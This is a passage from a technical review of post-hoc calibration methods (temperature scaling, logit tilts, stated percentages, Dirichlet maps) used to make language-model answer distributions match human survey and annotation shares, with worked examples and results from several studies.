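The extra numbers can cause overfitting. Kull and colleagues limit this by penalising large biases and large off-diagonal entries, and they choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation. On 14 image classifiers, each calibrated on 5,000 or 6,000 images, vector scaling had the best average rank for calibration by category, followed by Dirichlet calibration and then temperature scaling. A penalised version of matrix scaling did best on log loss, although matrix scaling had overfitted badly for Guo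 and colleagues. On many of the networks, Dirichlet calibration learned a correction very close to plain temperature scaling.

A survey researcher has far fewer than 5,000 questions. Having thousands of respondents to one question doesn't make up for this, because it only makes the estimated shares for that question more precise. The simpler combinations are therefore more promising. Even 15 parameters could not separate question A from question B in the earlier example, where the model gave both questions the same probabilities but people largely agreed on B.

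### Changing the spread but not the mean

With an ordered scale, one can combine a temperature with a bias and still have only one number to fit. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, wanted to spread out a model's answers without pulling their mean towards the middle of the scale, as a temperature does. They use

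$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the number of the option on the scale. The second factor is a logit bias that rises or falls steadily along the scale. For each temperature, a simple numerical search finds the $\beta$ that returns the mean to its original value, so only $T$ has to be fitted to human data. Of all the distributions with that mean, the result is the one closest to the temperature-scaled distribution in KL divergence.

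In the earlier example of a model with the right mean and the wrong spread, a temperature of 3 reduced the total variation distance to 0.12 but moved the mean from 2.01 to 2.21. Adding a tilt of $\beta = -0.28$ gives model shares of 0.27, 0.53, 0.14 and 0.07, compared with human shares of 0.30, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05. The tilt returns the mean to 2.01 and reduces the distance to 0.09.

The method does nothing on a yes-no question, because keeping the mean answer fixed determines both probabilities. It also requires ordered answers, so it doesn't apply to a question such as which party someone voted for.

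A more serious problem is that it preserves the model's mean even when that mean is wrong. On question A, the model's mean is 2.99 and the people's is 2.60. At a temperature of 5, the tilted probabilities are 0.09, 0.16, 0.42 and 0.33, so the share for "not at all" is more than twice the human share of 0.15. The distance is 0.20, compared with 0.14 for the temperature alone, and no other temperature brings it below about 0.19.

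Abels and colleagues tested the method on 35 questions from the World Values Survey, using ten countries and twelve models from the Gemma, Qwen, Ministral, GPT and Gemini families. For each question, they fitted the temperature on the other questions and applied it to that one. The correction brought the variance of the models' answers much closer to the human variance. This suggests that a model's answers are too narrow by a similar amount on different questions of one survey, and that a temperature fitted on some questions can correct the answers to others.

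The held-out result concerns variance, however, and a distribution can have the right variance and still be wrong. On question A, a temperature of about 3.5 with the matching tilt gives almost exactly the human variance of 0.74, but the total variation distance is still 0.23. Abels and colleagues rely on the prompt to set the mean, describing respondents by the values they expressed elsewhere in the survey.

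## Asking the model to state the distribution

Temperatures and logit biases both start from the probability a model gives each answer. Anyone running a model from downloaded weights can read those probabilities directly. Users of a commercial model get only what the company's interface returns, which for some leading models is now just text.

### What the interfaces still allow

OpenAI's interface has a setting for every correction described so far. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, developers can request the log-probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each position, set a sampling temperature between 0 and 2, and add a bias between −100 and 100 to any token. Support varies by model, though. The GPT-6 models can reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings unless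 they switch this reasoning off. They can switch it off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide.

OpenAI's list of settings to remove doesn't include logit bias, but Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed it as unsupported for reasoning models in documentation from the GPT-5 period.

Anthropic has made similar changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted a temperature, but OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists the setting as removed in Claude Opus 4.7, and developers must omit it under Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Claude Fable 5.2 always has reasoning on. The interface also rejects any request that supplies the opening words of the model's reply, which rules out Cappelletti and colleagues' remedy. Both companies still offer constrained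 decoding, which they call structured outputs, so a developer can require a reply to be a list of percentages in JSON.

Reasoning would complicate matters even if the log-probabilities were available. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to "not much" nine times out of ten and to "a fair amount" once, and that by the end of each run it is practically certain of its choice. The log-probabilities after any single run then show a probability near 1 for one answer. The model's real response distribution is an average over everything it might have written first. With $r$ for the reasoning and $y$ for the answer,

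$$p(y) = \sum_r p(r)\,p(y \mid r)$$

which here gives 0.90 and 0.10. Estimating it takes many runs, with or without log-probabilities.

### Getting shares out of text

The simplest substitute is to ask the same question many times and count the replies. With 400 replies, a share of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The counts estimate the probabilities the model samples from, which are too concentrated on one answer, so they still need correcting. Sampling makes this harder because unlikely answers may not appear at all. On question A, the model gives "a great deal" a probability of 0.01, so there is a 37% chance that it never appears in 100 replies. If the counts are 0, 4, 91 and 5, no temperature can raise the first share, because any power of zero is zero. A temperature of 5 then leaves a total variation distance of 0.19 from the human shares, compared with 0.14 when using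 the exact probabilities. Adding half a reply to each count before applying the temperature makes the first share nonzero and gives a distance of 0.13.

One can also ask the model for many draws in a single reply, such as a string of 30 option letters. This costs less than sending 30 separate requests, and each letter depends on the ones already written, so the model can avoid writing the same one every time.

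The third approach is to ask the model for percentages, which gives a verbalised distribution. If a researcher needs individual answers, a program can draw them from this distribution with an ordinary random number generator, so the model never has to behave randomly. For example, suppose the model states 10%, 30%, 45% and 15% for four options. The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks option 1 if the number is below 0.10, option 2 if it is between 0.10 and 0.40, option 3 if it is between 0.40 and 0.85, and option 4 if it is above 0.85.

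### A coin and three surveys

Meister and colleagues compared these approaches in 2024, first with a biased coin. Their prompt told the model the probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's log-probabilities for heads and tails were far from the probability in the prompt, although a fitted temperature helped. The model came much closer when it generated a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probability directly. Stating it only required copying a number from the prompt, so that result is not surprising. The error in the log-probabilities is more informative, because the model had been given the correct probability and so the error can't be put down to ignorance.

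Meister and colleagues then tested five models on three surveys. The first used 100 questions from Pew's panel of US adults, with answers broken down by party, sex and race. The second used the 100 questions from two international surveys on which countries disagreed most. For the third, they had 346 people each read summaries of 26 books and rate how likely they were to read them. Some prompts only named the group whose answers the model should give. Others also included that group's real answers to the five most similar questions. The table gives the average total variation distance over both kinds of prompt and all three surveys.

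| Model | Log-probabilities | With a fitted temperature | 30 draws in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Uniform guess | 0.363 | | | |

Stated percentages gave the best results for every model. GPT-4's score fell from 0.550 to 0.229 (lower is better), but more than half of that drop only brought it level with a blind guess, which scores 0.363. The remaining drop, from 0.363 to 0.229, is a better measure of what GPT-4 contributed, though part of it came from the real answers included in half of the prompts.

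With a fitted temperature, GPT-4 did nearly as well as with its stated percentages, and GPT-3.5 did about equally well with either. Meister and colleagues chose each temperature to minimise the distance on the same answers they then scored it on, and they fitted a separate one for each survey and kind of prompt. A single number can't overfit much on 100 questions, so the result within each survey is probably fair. But it doesn't show how well a temperature fitted on one survey would work on another, and the stated percentages needed no fitting. The temperature also cut GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.28 to 0.07 while the average distance was still 0.273, so a low ECE is again weak evidence of a close match on individual questions.

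Llama 3's distance of 0.469 after temperature scaling is oddly high. A high enough temperature makes all the options equally likely, so the best temperature should never do worse than a uniform guess, whose distance is 0.363. On the international questions alone, scaling raised the distance from 0.455 to 0.491, when a temperature of 1 would have left it unchanged. Missing probabilities for some options could explain the first result, since no temperature can raise a probability of zero, but they can't explain the second. The search probably missed the best temperature, so Llama 3's result is poor evidence that temperature scaling doesn't work.

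The international questions are closest to the task of matching the adults of one country. Opinions on them were often lopsided. For example, 95% of Pakistanis said drinking alcohol was morally unacceptable, while 67% of Japanese said it was acceptable. A uniform guess therefore did badly, with a distance of 0.486, and GPT-4's log-probabilities did about as badly, at 0.484. Fitting a temperature reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.303, and having it state percentages reduced it to 0.279. Claude Opus's stated percentages did best, at 0.241, but still put about a quarter of the probability on the wrong answers.

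Meister and colleagues call the difference between the last two columns of the table a knowledge-to-simulation gap: the models describe a distribution better than they sample from it. But 30 draws are a noisy sample even from a perfect source. Meister and colleagues put the average distance from that noise alone at 0.115. If it combines with the error in GPT-4's stated percentages as independent errors do, the expected distance is

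$$\sqrt{0.229^2 + 0.115^2} \approx 0.256$$

so noise could account for about half of GPT-4's rise from 0.229 to 0.278. For Claude Opus, the same estimate accounts for little more than a quarter of the rise, so its sampling problem looks more serious.

### Guessing as well as people do

Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the same distributions for the US survey and the books. The workers' average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.219 for Claude Opus's. Meister and colleagues find this discouraging because people are known to misjudge the opinions of the other party, and nobody would replace a survey with people's guesses about what others think. Their concern is reasonable, but the human baseline is rough because each question had only four estimates and about 70% of the workers were Democrats.

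When the prompt only named the group, for example, the models overestimated how keen Democrats were to read the books. On average, they predicted that 13% would be "very unlikely" to read a given book and 25% "very likely", but the real figures were 33% and 12%. Including real answers to similar questions greatly reduced this stereotyping.

The models also did worse on books than on politics. Meister and colleagues suggest that a group's preferences are harder to infer when the question isn't directly about its values. That may be true, but the human figures for books are also very imprecise, because each combination of book and group had only about 18 ratings. With four options and so few ratings, even a model that stated the true shares exactly would show a distance of around 0.15.

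These results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 23 October 2026, so the part of the comparison that used those models can't be rerun.

### Thirty-two million simulated answers

Ahnert and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2025, with ten newer models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Each prompt described a real survey participant and asked the model to predict that person's answer. They tested eight ways of getting an answer from the models, producing 32 million answers in all. They then averaged the predictions within groups, such as women or the residents of one state, and compared the averages with the groups' real answers.

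Three of the surveys asked how people had voted, and the fourth asked about social and cultural change. The table shows how much each method raised or lowered the distance from the human shares, compared with having the model pick one option. Distance is measured by total variation for the three voting surveys and by 1-Wasserstein distance for the fourth.

| Survey | Respondents | Stated percentages | First-token probabilities |
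|---|---|---|---|
| US election, 2016 | 4,270 | −0.048 | −0.004 |
| German election, 2017 | 1,976 | −0.108 | +0.360 |
| German election, 2025 | 6,771 | −0.012 | +0.611 |
| US social change, 2021 | 500 | +0.005 | −0.008 |

Stated percentages significantly improved the match in all three elections and made it slightly worse in the fourth survey. Over all the surveys together, they were the only method that did significantly better than first-token probabilities. (This leaves out runs with more than 10% invalid answers.)

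Percentages help when respondents with the same description vote differently. Suppose 80 of 100 such respondents voted for one candidate and 20 for the other. A model that picks the likelier candidate for each of them predicts 100 to 0, while a model that states 80% and 20% for each gets the group's split right, although it can't identify the 20. Ahnert and colleagues list some real cases of this kind, including a self-described strong Democrat from California who voted for Trump.

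The benefit varied a lot and was smallest for the 2025 German election, whose results were the least likely to be in the models' training data. The models may have based their percentages partly on outcomes of the earlier elections that were in that data. One recent election isn't enough to tell whether they did, however, and the German ballots also had many more options than the American one.

Smaller models' stated percentages were also unreliable because they depended on how the options were presented. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and switched between letters and full text, then checked whether the option with the highest percentage stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement, models with 1 to 3 billion parameters scored 0.07, while the largest models, with 32 to 70 billion, scored 0.60.

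Reasoning before answering didn't consistently improve the match for the two Qwen 3 models that could do it, and sometimes worsened it. This is relevant to the leading commercial models that no longer let users turn reasoning off, although those are far more capable than any model in the experiment. Neither Ahnert and colleagues nor Meister and colleagues tested a model that capable, so the size of the advantage for stated percentages on current systems is still unknown.

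### Correcting the stated percentages

Stated percentages can be overconfident too, and a temperature can correct them. Temperature scaling needs logits, which a written number doesn't come with, but *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logarithm of a stated probability can serve as one. Dividing these logarithms by $T$ and applying softmax then corrects the stated shares just as it corrects a model's own probabilities. The softmax also rescales the shares if they don't add up to 100%, which sometimes happens.

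Skipping the logarithm is an easy mistake that can greatly flatten the distribution. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so if one uses them directly as logits, no two can differ by more than 1, and no answer can be more than $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as another before a temperature is applied. With four options, a stated 100% becomes 48%, and stated shares of 10%, 30%, 45% and 15% become 21%, 26%, 30% and 22%. Fitting the temperature then has to undo this flattening. On a set of film reviews where the model's stated probabilities were overconfident, the fitted temperature was 0.31, which would normally indicate underconfidence.

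As an example of the correct version applied to a survey, suppose a model states 5%, 25%, 60% and 10% for question A, where people's answers split 10%, 35%, 40% and 15%. The distance between the two is 0.20, and a temperature of 1.8 reduces it to 0.075. The best temperature for the model's own probabilities only reduced the distance to 0.14, because those probabilities ranked option 4 above option 2. The stated shares in this example are in the right order, so a temperature can bring them closer to people's answers.

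Wang and colleagues tried the method on three text classification tasks, fitting a temperature on roughly 2,000 to 5,000 labelled examples for each, and the ECE fell on all three.

| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 1.12 | 0.64 | 1.39 |
| Emotions, 6 labels | 1.26 | 0.83 | 1.75 |
| Requests to a voice assistant, 60 labels | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.65 |

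The fitted temperatures are fairly close to 1, so these stated probabilities needed only mild correction. But Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident on two tasks and overconfident on the third. Using its film-review temperature on the voice requests would have worsened its overconfidence there. Temperatures for stated percentages therefore transfer poorly between tasks, as temperatures for logits do.

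*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more extreme case. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, stated its confidence on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. It answered somewhat under 60% of them correctly but usually stated a confidence close to 1. The best temperature was about 47.9, which turns a stated confidence of 0.99 into 0.52 and compresses the whole range from 0 to 1 into 0.38 to 0.62.

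That number exaggerates how unusual the model was. A stated confidence of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds, so the software must replace it with something slightly smaller. The upper limit of 0.62 implies a replacement within about one ten-billionth of 1. If the replacement had been 0.999, a temperature of about 14 would have produced the same limit. Survey percentages have a similar problem at 0%. A stated 0% stays at zero at every temperature, and if a small share replaces it, the corrected figure depends on the share chosen. At a temperature of 2, replacing it with 0.5% gives more than twice the corrected share that 0.1% does.

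The medical case also shows that a correction can do little when the stated numbers carry almost no information. Luo and colleagues wanted to find a subset of questions on which the model was at least 75% accurate. No confidence threshold achieved this before or after the correction, because temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

Both studies show how to rescale the numbers a model states, but only for questions with correct answers. A separate test is needed to determine whether a temperature fitted to one set of population shares improves the shares the model states for other questions.

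### Is describing a group the same as answering for it?

One objection is that stating a group's views is a different task from answering as its members would. Meister and colleagues partly accept this. They note that percentages alone aren't enough for uses such as piloting a survey, though they also suggest passing the percentages to an outside sampler.

The objection matters little for a single closed question, because the target is a set of shares and the test is how close the model gets to them. Letter probabilities don't come from a crowd of respondents either, since they are the probabilities one model assigns to its next token.

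Stating a separate distribution for each question omits the links between answers, which matters more when a study needs whole respondents. Suppose the same half of a population supports both a tax and a spending plan. Even if a model states both shares perfectly, drawing each answer separately at random will produce a simulated population in which only about 25% support both, instead of 50%. Stating percentages for described individuals, as in Ahnert and colleagues' experiment, recovers whatever part of that link the descriptions explain. Asking for the share of each *combination* of answers would capture all of it in principle, but ten questions with four options each have about a million combinations. For such studies, it may be better to train a model to sample faithfully.

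A model that states percentages might be repeating published survey results, such as Pew's, that it read in training. This would give a good score on old questions but wouldn't help with new ones, which are the ones worth simulating. Recall is an unlikely explanation for the results on book ratings, which were new when Meister and colleagues collected them, but it could explain the results on political questions. The fairest test uses questions whose results came out after the model's training data ends. In the 2025 German election, which came close to meeting this condition, stating percentages lowered the distance by only 0.012 compared with picking one option.

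## How closely post-hoc correction reproduces human disagreement

Most of the tests so far scored corrections on questions with a right answer, but a smaller group of experiments scores them against the full distribution of human answers. Much of this evidence comes from data annotation, because several people label each text or image and their labels form a response distribution for each of thousands of items. Surveys cover far fewer questions but have many more respondents per question.

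### Temperatures fitted to the majority's answer

Fitting a temperature requires choosing which answers count as correct, and the usual choice is the majority's. Suppose 70% of people say yes to each of a hundred questions and a model gives yes a probability of 0.95 each time. The majority always says yes, so the log loss against the majority's answers keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. If the loss is computed against each person's answers instead, the best temperature is $\ln 19 / \ln(7/3)$, or about 3.5, which lowers the model's probability of yes to 0.70.

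Real data also contain items where the model's top answer differs from the majority's. These keep the temperature from falling to zero, but it still comes out too low. Tao and colleagues prove this under simplifying assumptions and give an example from CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by about 51 people. For one image classifier, fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to the full spread of labels gave 3.18.

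In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to the share of people who chose each label, then scored both against the human shares on held-out items. For three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, where people mostly agree about what the photographs show, the temperature fitted to human shares was about 1.3 times as high as the one fitted to majority labels, and using the majority-label temperature raised the Brier score by only 0.003 on average. For text classifiers on ChaosNLI's sentence pairs, the ratio was about 2.2 to 3.5, and the Brier score rose by 0.079 on average.

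| Text classifier | Source of the sentences | Accuracy | Brier score, majority's temperature | Brier score, human shares' temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SNLI | 75% | 0.184 | 0.140 |
| BERT-base | SNLI | 71% | 0.206 | 0.156 |
| BERT-large | SNLI | 53% | 0.318 | 0.265 |
| DistilBERT | MNLI | 50% | 0.302 | 0.169 |
| BERT-base | MNLI | 53% | 0.284 | 0.165 |
| BERT-large | MNLI | 52% | 0.232 | 0.158 |

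The temperature fitted to majority labels does worse in every row, but the choice of labels may not explain the whole gap. Dogah fitted that temperature on a separate validation set and the other on half of the ChaosNLI items themselves, which are unusually contentious. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures on the same ChaosNLI items, and the gap was only 0.017 for one classifier and 0.020 for another.

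Dogah also reports that the drawback grows with model size on the SNLI items, but the evidence is weak. He treats the opposite trend on the MNLI items as inconclusive because the models were so inaccurate there, but BERT-large was nearly as inaccurate on the SNLI items. These text models all have 66 to 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

A more flexible correction doesn't help if it is fitted to the wrong target. Dogah found worse results in all nine of his comparisons when he replaced the temperature with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from the model's probabilities to the observed frequencies and requires only that the curve never falls. Tao and colleagues found that Dirichlet calibration fitted to majority labels usually did worse than a single temperature fitted to the same labels.

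Another method estimates the higher temperature without any data on human disagreement. It takes the average probability that the model fails to give the majority's answer, spreads that amount evenly over all the answers, and fits the temperature to the softened labels. For a ChaosNLI classifier, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against randomly drawn human answers from 0.106 to 0.042, compared with 0.032 when the temperature was fitted to the real votes. But on a set of skin photographs with simulated annotators, the method chose a temperature of 3.98 for one model, while fitting to the annotators' labels gave 2.68. The method depends on the model's average uncertainty being close to people's average disagreement, which nobody can check without some human data.

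### Correcting a classifier of abusive comments

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared correction with retraining, using 9,553 abusive Instagram comments. Five crowd workers had rated each comment, and the target was how their ratings split between mild, moderate and severe. All five gave the same rating for only 4.1% of comments. Bisharat and colleagues trained a text classifier on the majority ratings, corrected its probabilities in several ways, and scored the results on comments from posts the classifier had not seen.

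| Method | Brier score | Total variation distance | Share of the closable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0% |
| Temperature, fitted to majority ratings | 0.182 | 0.263 | 50% |
| 12-parameter map, fitted to majority ratings | 0.164 | 0.237 | 58% |
| 12-parameter map, fitted to human shares | 0.144 | 0.233 | 67% |
| Retraining on human shares, then the map | 0.137 | 0.228 | 70% |
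| Sampling-noise floor | 0.069 | – | 100% |

The correction uses Dirichlet calibration, a map with 12 parameters for three possible answers. Retraining the classifier on the share of people who chose each answer, without the map, scored 0.155, worse than correcting the original classifier.

The last column depends on the sampling-noise floor. Five ratings are a small sample of what people think, so even a model that knew the true shares would not match them exactly. If the true shares are $t_k$ and $n$ people rate each comment, the expected Brier score of a perfect model is

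$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(1-\sum_k t_k^2\Bigr)$$

If the true split is 60 to 40, even a perfect prediction has an expected error of 0.096 against five raters and about 0.0005 against 1,000 survey respondents. Bisharat and colleagues estimate that this floor averages 0.069 for their comments, so no method could reduce the error by more than $0.294 - 0.069 = 0.225$. Adjusting the temperature reduced it by 0.112, or 50% of that maximum.

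Their floor is probably somewhat low because they put the observed shares into the formula instead of the true ones, and small samples look more lopsided on average than the population they come from. With five raters, correcting for this gives a floor of about 0.086 and raises the 50%, 67% and 70% figures to about 54%, 72% and 75%, without changing the order of the methods.

A temperature fitted to the human shares scored 0.161. Fitting to human shares instead of majority ratings therefore improved the score by about 0.02 with either method, and fitting 12 numbers instead of one improved it by a little less with either target. A small neural network with about a thousand parameters scored 0.143, so the extra flexibility brought almost no further improvement.

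Bisharat and colleagues also tried a very crude method, which ignored the classifier's confidence and predicted the average human split for all comments with the same top answer. It scored 0.154, better than either temperature. By a rough calculation from their published figures, predicting the same average split for every comment would score about 0.2, which is still better than the uncorrected classifier. Much of the improvement from the corrections therefore came from undoing the harm caused by overconfidence.

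The results varied on two other datasets. The table shows the share of the closable gap that each method recovered.

| Dataset | Temperature | Map fitted to human shares | Retraining on human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments, 3 levels | 50% | 67% | 70% |
| Irony, yes or no | 63% | 63% | 67% |
| Abuse of chatbots, 5 levels | 27% | 22% | 32% |

The map did better than a temperature only on the abusive comments. It did worse on the chatbot data, perhaps because a map of this kind needs 30 parameters for five levels and can overfit. No method recovered a third of the gap on the chatbot data. Bisharat and colleagues attribute the differences in how much of the gap a temperature recovered to how overconfident each classifier was at the start, so a high percentage can partly reflect high initial overconfidence.

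All the systems in these tables are classifiers trained for one task on thousands of labelled examples, and none is a chat assistant.

### One prediction for men and women

The irony data also include the annotators' gender. Men and women called nearly the same share of items ironic, 32% and 30%, but their majority answers differed on 26% of the items. The table gives the Brier score against each group's answers.

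| Model | Men's answers | Women's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
| The same model, corrected | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
| Trained on human shares | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.038 |

Correction brought the model much closer to both groups, and training on human shares brought it slightly closer still. The difference between the groups stayed at about 0.04. The model gives the same distribution for an item regardless of who is answering, so it can't match both groups where they differ.

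The lasting difference doesn't prove that the model represents women less well. Bisharat and colleagues point out that a group with fewer answers, or more divided ones, has a higher noise floor, and they didn't calculate separate floors for men and women. They also tested only one pair of groups on a fairly harmless subject.

### The same corrections on chat assistants

Bisharat and colleagues also gave the abusive comments to two assistants, with the same instructions the crowd workers had received. Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.342 before correction and 0.149 after they applied a 12-parameter map fitted to human shares (lower is better). GPT-4o-mini, whose average confidence was 0.96, reached 0.160. So an assistant can come close to a corrected specialist classifier if someone has labelled thousands of similar comments to fit the map. But Qwen's score is only slightly better than the crude method's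 0.154, and GPT-4o-mini's is worse.

In a harder test, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four assistants read 2,000 Reddit comments and pick the emotions in each from a list of 28 categories (*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*). The researchers collected 40 replies per comment and compared the resulting share for each emotion with the choices of three to five people. They fitted each correction on four fifths of the comments and tested it on the rest. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

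| Model | No correction | Temperature | Bias for each emotion | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

The best correction reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models and by 1% for Qwen. Adjusting the temperature barely helped any of them. The first three models chose "disapproval" far more often than people did, which calls for a bias correction instead. Qwen had no such strong preference, and the bias correction increased its divergence.

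RoBERTa, a small classifier trained on the same collection of comments, scored 0.299 without correction. The comparison may favor RoBERTa, since its training data could have included some of the 2,000 comments. The temperature correction was also at a disadvantage because it can't raise the share of an emotion that never appeared in the 40 replies. With so few people per comment, sampling noise would keep even a perfect model's score well above zero. Even so, the contrast with the abusive comments is large. Choosing among 28 emotions leaves much more room for errors that vary between comments.

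### School test questions

Even on test questions with a correct answer, a model's probabilities can be compared with the share of pupils who chose each option. Test developers want to know how closely the two match because a wrong option that nobody picks is useless, and finding such options takes a pilot study with hundreds of pupils or more. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 assistants 549 multiple-choice questions from US school tests in reading, history and economics, and 504 from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. They averaged each option's probability over four orderings, with every option appearing once in each position.

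They then fitted a separate temperature for each model and each set of questions, using the same pupils' answers that they scored the model on. The results are therefore the best that adjusting the temperature could achieve on those answers, and they don't measure how well a fitted temperature would work on new questions.

The larger models came closer to the pupils' answers after this correction, but only a few very large ones did significantly better than a simple baseline, and only on one set of Cambridge questions. The baseline gives the correct option the same probability on every question in a set and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. The models usually chose the right answer, but they couldn't predict which wrong answers pupils would choose.

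Suppose 45% of pupils choose the correct option, 40% choose one tempting wrong option, and 10% and 5% choose the other two. If a model gives the correct option 0.97 and each wrong option 0.01, the wrong options stay equal at every temperature. The best temperature gives each of them about 0.18, which still leaves a total variation distance of 0.22 from the pupils' answers. If a model ranks the wrong options, changing the temperature keeps that ranking even if it is wrong.

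The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which questions pupils found hard. On the Cambridge set with the best results, the correlation between a model's probability for the correct answer and the share of pupils who got it right ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Most other sets had weaker correlations. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds the correlation was negative, so the models tended to be more confident where pupils did worse.

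One weakness is that the prompt told the models to select the correct answer and never mentioned pupils, so even a model that could predict exactly how ten-year-olds go wrong was not asked to do so. The experiment therefore tests post-hoc correction on models instructed to answer correctly, which is a harder starting point than models instructed to answer as a particular group.

### What recalibration can repair

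These results have a common explanation in the mathematics of forecasting. Let $s$ be a model's probabilities for a question and $q$ the human shares. Now collect all the questions for which the model gives the same probabilities, and let $c$ be the average human shares over that group. Averaged over all questions, the Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s-q\|^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\|s-c\|^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\|c-q\|^2$$

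There is no cross term because the differences between $q$ and $c$ average to zero within each group. The term with $s-c$ measures reliability, meaning how far the model's stated probabilities are from what people answer on average when it states them. The term with $c-q$ measures how much the human shares vary among questions that the model treats as the same. With $\bar q$ for the average human shares over all questions, it equals

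$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c-q\|^2 \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,\|q-\bar q\|^2 \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,\|c-\bar q\|^2$$

The last quantity is the model's resolution. It is high if different model outputs go with different human answers, and zero if the outputs carry no information about people's answers. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split into reliability and resolution from yes-no forecasts to any finite number of outcomes. The split holds for every strictly proper score, including log loss.

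Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) use it in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* to show the limit of post-hoc correction. A correction must treat two questions with the same $s$ alike, as with questions A and B. At best, the correction replaces $s$ with $c$, which brings the reliability term to zero and leaves the other term unchanged.

Suppose 90% of people say yes to half the questions and 50% say yes to the rest, while the model assigns yes a probability of 0.99 every time. The average share of yes is 0.70, so the reliability term is $2 \times 0.29^2 = 0.168$ and the remaining term is $2 \times 0.20^2 = 0.08$. (The factor of 2 counts both yes and no.) A perfect correction changes every 0.99 to 0.70, which cuts the Brier score by about two thirds, from 0.248 to 0.08. But the corrected model still gives the same probability for questions that divide people and questions on which they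 largely agree.

The ECE doesn't measure resolution. When Tao and colleagues fitted a ChaosNLI classifier's temperature to human votes instead of majority labels, the ECE against randomly drawn answers fell by more than two thirds, but the Brier score fell only from 0.537 to 0.520.

The theorem strictly applies only to questions with identical probabilities, and real models rarely assign exactly the same probabilities to two questions. A sufficiently complicated correction could give each question its own answer, but it would be memorising the fitting data. A correction that works on new questions has to treat similar probabilities similarly. The thousand-parameter network gained no more than 0.001 over the 12-parameter map, which is consistent with this explanation.

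### Do models know which questions divide people?

The benefit of a correction therefore depends on whether the model's probabilities already distinguish divisive questions from others. Bisharat and colleagues tested this by using their classifier's uncertainty to pick out disputed comments. The AUC (area under the curve) was 0.54, meaning that a randomly chosen disputed comment had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen undisputed one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting the probabilities left detection near chance and raised the correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement only from 0.12 to 0.14.

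After correction, the models' probabilities matched people best on comments with a 3–2 split (Brier scores of 0.06 to 0.07) and worst on unanimous ones (0.32 to 0.34). The models had learned to predict moderate disagreement for almost every comment.

Other measurements are also low. The four assistants in the emotion study had correlations of 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the specially trained RoBERTa. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), Riedler, Orth and colleagues had the same five people judge 225 statements against a caption and then against the photograph it described. The uncertainty of 13 image-reading models only weakly tracked the people's uncertainty.

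These correlations understate how well models track human disagreement, because a handful of annotators gives a noisy measure of it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) offers more favourable evidence, based on how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one answer. On the BABE dataset, human agreement rose with this concentration for Luna and Sonnet 5, but the relationship was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B. Luna and Sonnet 5 are both much newer than the models in most of these experiments.

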